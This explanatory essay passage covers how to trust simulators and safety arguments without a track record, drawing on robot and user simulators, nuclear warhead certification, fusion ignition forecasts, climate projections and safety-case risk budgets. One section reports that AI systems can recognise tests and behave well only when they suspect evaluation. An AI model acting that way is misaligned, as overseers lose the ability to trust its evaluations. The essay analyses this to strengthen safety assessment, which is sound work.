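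But a bad simulator makes the estimate less precise. Suppose simulation and reality gave different results in 15 of the 100 repeated scenes, with the simulator too optimistic in 12 and too pessimistic in 3. The 95% margin of error is then about 7.6 points, compared with 9.1 points for the 100 real trials alone. Matching that precision without the simulator would take about 144 real trials. More simulated scenes would hardly help, since even an infinite number would leave a margin of 7.4 points. If the two disagreed in more than about 22 scenes and the overall correction stayed the same, engineers would get a more precise estimate from the real trials alone.

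Measured savings are of a similar size. Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, using 60 objects both in simulation and in reality. For one policy, simulated and real scores correlated at 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160, saving over 25% of the trials needed to get an interval that narrow from real trials alone. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was a little over 20%. When they tested the second policy only from easier starting positions, the correlation was −0.05 and the simulator saved no trials.

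This method gives a guarantee that holds for any number of trials. Its main premise is that the scenes, including those chosen for real trials, are random draws from the conditions in which people will use the robot. The experiment met this premise only approximately, because the additional simulated objects came from an online collection rather than from the same source as the real ones. The premise fails more seriously if engineers test the robot in a tidy laboratory and then sell it to families with toddlers.

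The number of real trials still limits what can be learned about rare harms. If the simulator omits a harm that occurs once in 1,000 runs, 60 real trials have only about a 6% chance of including it. Even if the simulated and real results agree in all 60 pairs, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 5% by the 3/N rule.

Simulated failures can still be worth checking one by one. The Google DeepMind team searched for dangerous behaviour in edited scenes. In one, a robot told to grab a red block touched a person's hand, and in another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props to avoid hurting anyone and saw the same behaviour. But a scene in which the simulated robot behaves well gets no such check unless someone picks it.

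### Simulated customers

Many tests of AI agents need someone for the agent to talk to, and developers often use a language model to play that person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 such simulators with 451 people. The people and the simulators gave the same AI agent the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

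The simulated customers were too helpful. They tended to give all the necessary details at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of the people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of the people's. On an overall index of likeness to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

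More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. In a small trial with GPT-5-mini, describing human habits in the prompt moved some of the model's habits closer to people's but lowered the overall index from 70.9 to 64.6. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor grasp of the tasks.

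The benchmark's automatic grading, which checks whether the company's database ends up in the expected state, was also unreliable. Of the conversations it marked as failures, the human participants judged 71% successful, and of those it marked as successes, they judged a third to be failures or only partly successful. Correcting a simulator with real outcomes doesn't help much if those outcomes are measured by the wrong criterion.

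In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the language model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. Simulated customers substituted least well for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A correction calculated from one group of customers could therefore be wrong for another.

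Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. If those tasks were chosen at random, this would supply the paired trials that prediction-powered inference needs. But their participants were paid to play customers. Someone whose flight has been cancelled has more at stake, and someone trying to defraud the airline has a reason to behave in ways no participant would.

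### AI systems that recognise a test

An AI may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural safety evaluations. Suppose an AI recognises 90% of sandbox episodes as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only 3,000 of 30,000 clean episodes then provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the 3/N bound rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If it recognises every episode, the sandbox provides no such evidence.

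One remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests a new model by having it respond in contexts taken from recorded conversations with an earlier one. Models suspected an evaluation about as often in these tests as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests. The method also predicted real rates of misbehaviour before release, and it clearly outperformed simpler forecasts for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half.

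These predictions are scored forecasts, and a company that makes them at every release can build a track record. The record covers fairly common problems in the kinds of conversation people already have. In its own comparison, OpenAI says traditional tests remain better for rare but severe risks. Recorded conversations also can't show what people will ask for once a new model can do something the old one couldn't.

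### What assurance specialists ask for

Established procedures for approving simulators assume that engineers can check the simulator against independent measurements. According to Oefinger and colleagues, none of these procedures had been adapted to generative world models. A 2024 white paper from an IEEE working group on autonomous driving mentioned such models but set no criteria for accepting their results.

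Two pieces from 2026 describe what the criteria should cover. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* updates a set of principles for managing AI systems. Whoever deploys a system trained or tested in a learned environment must first establish that the environment is valid for the intended use. The principles also require real-world validation before deployment, measurements of how well results transfer, and safe behaviour when the system meets something the environment left out. Developers must also defend the simulator, because an attacker who corrupted it could affect every system tested in it.

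Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that accurate prediction isn't enough. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without representing what happens to a particular car when visibility gets worse. Zou wants models to state their assumptions, causal relations, uncertainty and operating limits, so that engineers can tell during use when a safety claim no longer holds.

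Both pieces recommend sensible evidence, but neither sets a limit on how far simulation and reality may differ. That limit has to depend on the use. A few hundred paired trials might be enough for a robot that sorts toy fruit, but not for a system whose failures could kill people.

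## Fields that certified models without the decisive test

Other fields have had to rely on models without the test that would settle whether those models were right. After the United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in 1992, its laboratories still had to judge whether the warheads would work. Fusion researchers designed experiments for a result that no laboratory had achieved, and climate modellers published projections that nobody could check for decades. We can now compare the predictions in fusion and climate science with what happened, but we can't do the same for warheads while the moratorium lasts.

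### Nuclear warheads and the ratio of margin to uncertainty

Every year, the directors of three US laboratories tell the Secretary of Energy in writing whether the nuclear stockpile is safe and reliable and whether test explosions need to resume. Since 2001, according to the National Academies, the laboratories have supported these judgements with a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the government has made QMU the main method for certifying warheads.

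QMU divides an explosion into stages and checks that each delivers enough to set off the next. In a two-stage weapon, the first stage, or primary, has to release a minimum amount of energy to set off the secondary. Suppose the best estimate of that minimum is 10 units, though it could be as high as 11.5. The best estimate of the primary's output at the low end of its normal range is 14, though it could be as low as 13. The margin M is 14 − 10, or 4. The uncertainty U is 1.5 + 1, or 2.5, so M/U is 1.6. Even if both estimates are wrong by the full amount, the primary still delivers 13 units when the secondary needs 11.5.

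If U really limits both errors, any ratio above 1 guarantees that this stage works. But the errors may have no firm limit, so the laboratories want a ratio well above 1. They also had no agreed definition of U when the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed QMU for Congress in 2009. Some uncertainties could mean one standard deviation and others two. In the example, the ratio is 1.6 under either definition, but if the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, the chance of failure is about 1.3% when the uncertainties mean one standard deviation and one in 220,000 when they mean two.

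The estimates come from simulations, old underground tests and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. According to the review's main chapter, the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, the simulations contain four "knobs", adjustable numbers that stand in for physics nobody understands in detail. The laboratories set these numbers to match the old tests, so the simulations agree with those tests partly because they were adjusted to. To estimate uncertainty, the laboratories mostly varied the simulation's inputs and measured how much the output changed. This can't reveal a mechanism that the simulation omits, just as an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. The reviewers wrote that only comparison with experiments can measure this kind of error.

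They still called QMU "sound and valuable", mainly because it organises the evidence and shows where more research would help. They found the ratio most useful for tracking one design over time. For instance, if a warhead's margin shrinks as the gas inside it ages, engineers can use the ratio to decide when to replace the gas, even if the ratio's absolute value is doubtful. QMU can't certify a warhead by itself, and it depends heavily on the judgement of experienced designers.

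The reviewers thought that laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a test explosion if its design was "close" enough to tested ones. But nobody had a good way to measure closeness, and the reviewers asked the laboratories to look for one. Detecting whether a case lies inside a world model's validated domain involves the same difficulty. QMU is most credible for existing warheads, because there the laboratories need to judge whether an ageing copy of a tested design still works.

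The review also separates two meanings of "90% reliable". It can mean that manufacturing varies and one warhead in ten fails, or that all the warheads are practically identical and there is a 10% chance that none works because the designers have misunderstood some material. Using two warheads raises the chance that at least one works to 99% in the first case but leaves it at 90% in the second. A mechanism missing from a safety world model is like the misunderstood material, because it affects every AI system whose checker uses that model.

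### Predicting fusion ignition

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder emits X-rays that crush a tiny capsule of heavy hydrogen until its atoms fuse. Ignition means the fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered.

NIF's first ignition campaign ran from 2010 to 2012. The best simulations had predicted that its designs would ignite, or at least that the fusion would noticeably heat its own fuel. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) reported that neither had happened. On a scale where 1 corresponds to a megajoule of fusion energy, the experiments had reached about 0.1. Modellers had to adjust the simulated X-rays by up to 60% to reproduce the capsule's measured behaviour. The capsule wall began to contaminate the fuel at an implosion speed of about 300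 kilometres per second, but the design needed 370.

The outside reviewers, who had seen these results, considered ignition by the end of 2012 "highly unlikely". The campaign ended that September without ignition, as Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012) reported. Several reviewers were too optimistic in expecting success within a few years. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013) was more cautious and noted that the gap between simulation and experiment was "not well understood".

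Physicists later explained much of that gap. Osolin (2015), in *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies*, describes simulations that included newly identified flaws in the implosions. For one shot from March 2012, a simulation of a perfectly symmetrical implosion produced 79 times as many neutrons as the experiment. A three-dimensional simulation that included uneven X-rays, surface roughness and the thin film holding the capsule produced only 1.4 times as many. But the modellers already knew the experimental result when they ran it, so they were explaining the result rather than forecasting it. Ignition was still years away. *Analysis of NIF scaling using physics informed machine learning* counts more than 120 experiments with frozen fuel layers over eight years, none of which ignited.

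Better capsules and more efficient cylinders gradually raised the yield. In August 2021, a shot released 1.35 megajoules, about 70% of the laser energy. The team repeated the design several times and found that small flaws in the capsule or the laser pulse greatly changed the result. The repeats provided a measure of how much real shots vary, which the simulations lacked.

Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, explain how they used the repeats:

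1. They ran about 30,000 simulations of the capsule with different flaws and trained a neural network to imitate them, because the next step requires about a million runs.
2. For each real shot, they worked out which combinations of eight inputs, such as lopsided X-rays or contaminated fuel, would reproduce the measurements.
3. They combined the shots into one distribution of the things that go wrong at NIF.
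4. They adapted the network to the next design with a few dozen new simulations, and calculated how that design would perform if the same things went wrong.

The next design used 2.05 megajoules of laser energy instead of 1.9 and a thicker capsule that tolerated defects better. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), which runs NIF, the team told the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot that the design had a 50.2% chance of igniting. The model's estimate for the August 2021 shot was 17.3%. On 5 December 2022, the new design released 3.15 megajoules.

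Other accounts give different figures. Kustowski and colleagues' 2023 slides list probabilities of 48% and 7%. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports a figure of 74% for the December shot in the paper Spears and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. It also describes later changes to the model's physics that raised the figure from about 50% to 70%, so the 74% was probably calculated after the shot. Only the earlier figure can be scored as a forecast. Its Brier score is about 0.25. Using 74% would lower the score to 0.07 and make the forecast look much better than it was.

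A 50% forecast gets nearly the same score whether or not the event happens, so the success alone is weak evidence about the model. The predicted yield was a better test. The team expected two to three times the 2021 record, and the shot produced 2.3 times. Kelli Humbird, one of the modellers, said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". The team then predicted later shots, and Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues wrote that these "begin to form a validation set". They report that further shots at the higher laser energy agreed with the predictions. NIF is now building an ordinary track record, but from at most a few dozen ignition attempts a year.

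Both the model and the experiments changed between 2012 and 2022. The modellers learned the flaws from real shots instead of assuming that shots would be nearly perfect. By 2022 the model had to extrapolate only from 70% of the laser energy to more than 100%, whereas in 2010 nobody had come close to ignition.

### Grading climate projections

Checking climate models against outcomes took even longer, because the warming has to become large enough to stand out from natural variation. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature published from 1970 onwards with the temperatures measured after each was published, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten matched the observations within the margin of error. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

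A climate projection gives the warming that would follow if emissions took a certain path, so the researchers also compared the warming per unit of forcing, where forcing is the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the Earth's energy balance. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

Most of the error in James Hansen's 1988 climate projections came from overestimating emissions rather than from misjudging how the climate would respond. Scenario B, which Hansen and colleagues considered most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. Its forcing also rose 27% faster than in reality, mostly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, such as the gases once used in refrigerators. Adjusting for the faster forcing (1.54 divided by 1.27) leaves an overestimate of about 21%, which is within the margin of error.

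The correction can also lower a score. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change:

| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill after correcting for forcing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario A (high emissions) | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario B (middle) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
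| Hansen, 1988, scenario C (drastic cuts) | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Mitchell's projection was nearly right because two errors roughly cancelled. Like several others from the 1970s, it ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made the modelled climate respond too strongly, and it left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. Anyone using such a model to compare policies on carbon dioxide would have overestimated their effect, despite the model's excellent record on temperature.

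The same check is necessary for a safety world model. Suppose a model predicts that sending an AI's discount offer to 10,000 customers will bring in 1,000 orders. The offer instead goes to 20,000 customers and brings in 2,000 orders. The forecast was half the actual total, but the model was right that the offer would bring in one order for every ten customers. Developers who keep a frozen copy of the model can rerun it with the actions the AI actually took and grade that prediction instead.

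Such corrections have limits. The correction assumes that warming rises in proportion to forcing, but in Hansen's scenario C forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000. As a result, the correction made scenario C look much worse, even though all three of his scenarios came from the same model. RealClimate (2019) adds that the real forcing is uncertain, mainly because of aerosols, and that different kinds of forcing can have different effects. This uncertainty widens the margin of error, so a projection can more easily count as consistent.

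The record is also smaller than the count of 17 projections suggests, because they came from 11 papers and three reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and five of them were by Hansen's group. The models were obsolete by the time anyone could grade their projections.

More importantly, the correction removes human behaviour from the test. That is fair to climate modellers, who take emissions as given and don't claim to predict them. The same allowance would not be fair for a world model of an economy, which has to predict how people respond to an AI's actions. The climate record therefore supports trusting models that predict how physical systems respond to human choices, but not models that predict what people will choose.

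### What a learned model of an open environment would have

Known physics helped in all three fields. At NIF, it let the modellers use shots of one design to predict the results of another. A bell curve fitted to the yields of the 2021 design would have described further shots of that design, but it couldn't have predicted the effect of a thicker capsule. However, the 2012 campaign's predictions failed despite well-established physics and some of the world's most detailed simulations. A learned model of people or markets has no comparable equations, so its first predictions outside its data deserve less trust than the 2012 predictions did.

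Partial tests are easier to run, such as grading routine predictions or running an AI in a sandbox, much as weapons laboratories test components. Weapons designers know roughly which stages an explosion must pass through, so they know what a component test tells them about the whole weapon, although their list of stages was incomplete, according to the 2009 review. Nobody has such a list for the ways an AI's actions could lead to a disaster in an economy.

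Developers can also correct a learned model with data, as the NIF team did, when failures do little harm and the developers can approach the dangerous region gradually. The NIF team could fail more than a hundred times, then repeat its best shot to see what varied. Developers could improve a learned model of a chemical reaction this way, starting with small quantities. For a bank run or an epidemic, a small trial may not show what happens at full scale, and each real one may be unlike the last.

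## Combining several kinds of evidence

Developers will rarely rely on one substitute for a track record. They might test a world model in a sandbox, add a detector for unfamiliar cases and block any action whose predicted risk is above a limit. Someone then has to work out how much confidence these measures together justify.

Engineers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a safety case as claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. A broad claim, such as "this agent rarely loses customer data", rests on narrower claims, and the narrowest rest on evidence such as test results. A step in the argument may also have a side condition, for instance that testers used the version of the software that customers will get. Bloomfield and Rushby note in *Quantifying Confidence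 in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) that these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

### When failure probabilities multiply

Suppose a world model is wrong about 2% of actions, a detector misses 10% of the unfamiliar cases in its tests, and harm requires both to fail. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.2%, which is correct only if the detector also misses 10% of the cases in which the model is wrong. If both rely on the same incomplete summary of the situation, the detector might miss all of those cases, and both would then fail 2% of the time, ten times the product. If nobody knows how the failures depend on each other, the only safe upper limit is the smaller of the two rates.

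Multiplying the confidence figures for successive steps is valid even if the steps are not independent, provided each figure takes the earlier steps into account. Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined the claim that a developer would withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. This required detecting a new kind of cyberattack (48% confidence), revising the safety case after detection (81%), and taking the system offline once the safety case no longer held (56%). The product is about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider multiplication exact here because each step is conditional on the one before.

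If any one of several failures is enough to cause harm, adding their probabilities gives an upper bound on the probability of harm. This holds however the failures depend on each other, although the sum may count some harms twice.

### Two arguments for the same claim

Safety cases sometimes support one claim with two separate lines of argument, such as a mathematical proof and a long series of tests. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) works out how much the second line adds. In its example, each line has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption and leaves 10% doubt about the claim even if its assumptions are true, so one line alone gives 81% confidence. More tests could reduce the doubt that comes from limited evidence but couldn't raise confidence above 90%, because an assumption might still be false.

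With two lines of evidence, confidence depends on the chance that both assumptions are false. If that chance is 1%, as it would be if the assumptions were independent, confidence rises to 89.1%. If it is 5%, confidence is 85.5%, and if the assumptions are always false together, confidence stays at 81%. These figures are conservative because they add no confidence for cases where both lines are sound. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar warning about two arguments that each provide 49% confidence. If the arguments were independent, together they would provide 74%, but the real figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

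Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled the dependence in more detail. One line of argument verifies a system against its specification, which describes what the system should do. The other tests the system, using an "oracle" to judge whether each test passed. In one example, verification alone and testing alone each left a 12% doubt about the claim. Multiplying the doubts would give 1.4%, but the two lines together left 4.5%, which is still a large improvement. In another example, adding successful tests to a successful verification raised confidence only from 67.018% to 67.025%.

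A second line of evidence can even lower confidence. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, successful tests alone gave 99.96% confidence, but adding a successful verification reduced it to 96.7%. They assumed that any system would pass verification against a wrong specification, while few would pass against a correct one. Passing therefore raised the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. A wrong specification also made a wrong oracle more likely, so the successful tests became much weaker evidence. They acknowledge that some of the beliefs in this example look unrealistic, and they don't know how often real experts would face such a case.

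Different kinds of evidence about a world model can share the same weakness. If the definition of harm leaves out damage to backups, a verifier can prove that an action is harmless and a sandbox test can record no harm, even though the action destroys every backup. The two results agree because both rely on the same faulty definition.

### A risk budget for a software agent

Consider an AI agent that deploys software updates on a company's servers. Before each deployment, a world model predicts the consequences, and a checker blocks the update if the predicted chance of harm is above 1 in 10,000. A detector hands unfamiliar deployments to an engineer. Harm can still get through in three ways:

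| How harm gets through | Chance per deployment | Source of the number | Guaranteed or reassured? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The deployment is outside the validated domain and the detector misses it | 1% × 5% = 5 in 10,000 | Past logs, and tests on changes that engineers invented | Only reassured |
| The model makes an error inside the validated domain | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 clean sandbox episodes | Guaranteed for the sandbox, with 95% confidence; only reassured for the real servers |
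| The model predicts a small risk and the checker accepts it | 1 in 10,000 | The checker's limit | Guaranteed, if the checker's code is correct |
| Total | 7 in 10,000 | | Only reassured |

The total is a sum, so it doesn't require the three problems to be independent. The product in the top row relies on the detector missing 5% of the unfamiliar deployments that really occur, but engineers measured that rate on changes they could think of. The budget is pessimistic because it counts every missed deployment as harmful, and optimistic because it leaves out any harm caused by the engineer who takes over.

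The top row makes up about 70% of the total and has the weakest evidence. Suppose the company moves to a new cloud provider, and the detector misses 50% of the unfamiliar deployments that result. The top row rises to 50 in 10,000 and the total to 52. Over 1,000 deployments, the expected number of harmful ones rises from at most 0.7 to at most 5.2. If the move also makes unfamiliar deployments three times as common, the total becomes 152 in 10,000. The sandbox results would be the same in both cases, so they would not show the increase.

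The argument behind the budget may also be wrong in a way that no row allows for. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of assessments made before operation that failed badly. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which people are 90% confident in an argument that a mission has a one in ten million chance of an accident, and the chance is 1% if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument. Under the same assumptions, the agent's budget rises from 7 in 10,000 to about 16 in 10,000.

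### What harm-free operation adds

Operating the agent without harm should reduce this doubt. Ordinary Bayesian inference could calculate by how much, but it requires a prior probability for every possible rate of harm, and few people can justify a belief that detailed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some target. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the observed record.

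Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate of harm is at most ε, and suppose *n* deployments pass without harm. To claim that the rate is at most some higher limit *p*, the worst prior puts θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above *p*. This makes a good system and a bad one as hard to tell apart as the belief allows. Confidence in the claim is then at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

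Suppose the engineers are 90% confident in their budget, so θ is 0.9 and ε is 0.0007, and they want to claim that at most 1% of deployments cause harm. After 100 harm-free deployments their confidence is 95.8%, and after 500 it is 99.9%. They reach 95% after 80, whereas the 3/N rule, which uses no prior belief, requires about 300. (The two kinds of confidence mean different things, but people use both for such decisions.)

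This mainly helps rule out a badly wrong budget. A limit of 1% is about 14 times the budget. For a limit of 8 in 10,000, even 1,000 harm-free deployments raise confidence only from 90% to 90.9%, because a rate just above that limit would probably produce a similar record.

Choosing a cautious prior by intuition is risky because naive attempts at caution can produce overconfidence, as Zhao and colleagues show. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim and on what people observe. The records also need enough detail. For example, a log might record that a checker made four errors in 50,000 decisions without distinguishing false alarms from missed harms. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle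 Software* that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them conservatively.

### Earning a record in stages

Developers can deploy a system before they have evidence for its whole lifetime. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes starting at a scale small enough to contain the risk, then using harm-free operation to justify expanding use.

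Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an aircraft type that may need assurance for a billion hours over its lifetime, but perhaps only 100,000 in its first year. If engineers are 95% confident that the system has no faults, then *n* hours without failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more, so 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough for the first year. Most of that assurance comes from the prior belief, because in the worst case the testing lowers the chance of a failure in the next 10*n* hours only from 5% to about 3.6%.

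It would be hard to justify 95% confidence that a learned world model has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves think it is currently infeasible to understand machine learning well enough for such confidence. Developers with a weaker prior belief can begin where errors do little harm. The software agent could first update the developers' own test servers, where they could undo a bad deployment by spending an hour restoring backups. It could then work for a few customers whose systems are easy to restore, and later for larger ones. The developers would score the model's forecasts at each stage to build a real track record.

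Staged deployment can also improve the weakest row of the budget. Suppose engineers review 10,000 real deployments and find five outside the validated domain that the detector missed. They can be 95% confident that the long-run rate is at most about 10.5 in 10,000, if the deployments are independent and conditions stay the same. That is higher than the original estimate of 5 in 10,000, but it is based on real changes rather than ones the engineers invented.

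The record is much weaker evidence once conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how strongly a self-driving car's winter record supports its safety in summer. They assumed 90% confidence that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure gave as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less. Staged deployment usually moves from easier conditions to harder ones, so developers can't assume that the new conditions are no more dangerous, and they need to start small again at each stage.

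Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects that early users face more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but consider the approach ethical if the estimated risk is tolerable at every stage. Starting on the developers' own servers also puts most of the risk on the people who chose it. However, if even the smallest real trial could cause a catastrophe, there is no low-stakes stage to start from.

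### Do precise totals hide uncertain premises?

A figure like "7 in 10,000" can make a guess look like a measurement. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had serious doubts about its rubber seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, understated how much was unknown.

Some methods of calculating confidence make this worse. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined 12 of them and found that all could give implausible results. In one case, when they reduced confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%, even though the list could now have omitted almost any hazard.

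Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people should check whether the argument holds together before calculating any probabilities. They would reject a safety case with such a doubtful list before assigning it a number. They add that words can mislead too, as when planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood a "fair chance" of success in different ways. They admit that they invented the probabilities in one of their own examples, but argue that readers can learn more from the relationships between the numbers than from their values.

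This is a good defence of the agent's budget, provided the engineers publish the rows and their evidence along with the total. Running ten times as many sandbox episodes, if all were clean, would lower the total only from 7 to 6.1 in 10,000, whereas halving the detector's miss rate would lower it to 4.5. After the move to the new cloud provider, the extra episodes would lower the total from 52 to 51.1, and getting the miss rate back to 5% would lower it to 7. A manager who sees only the total may well spend the money on sandbox episodes, because they are much easier to buy.
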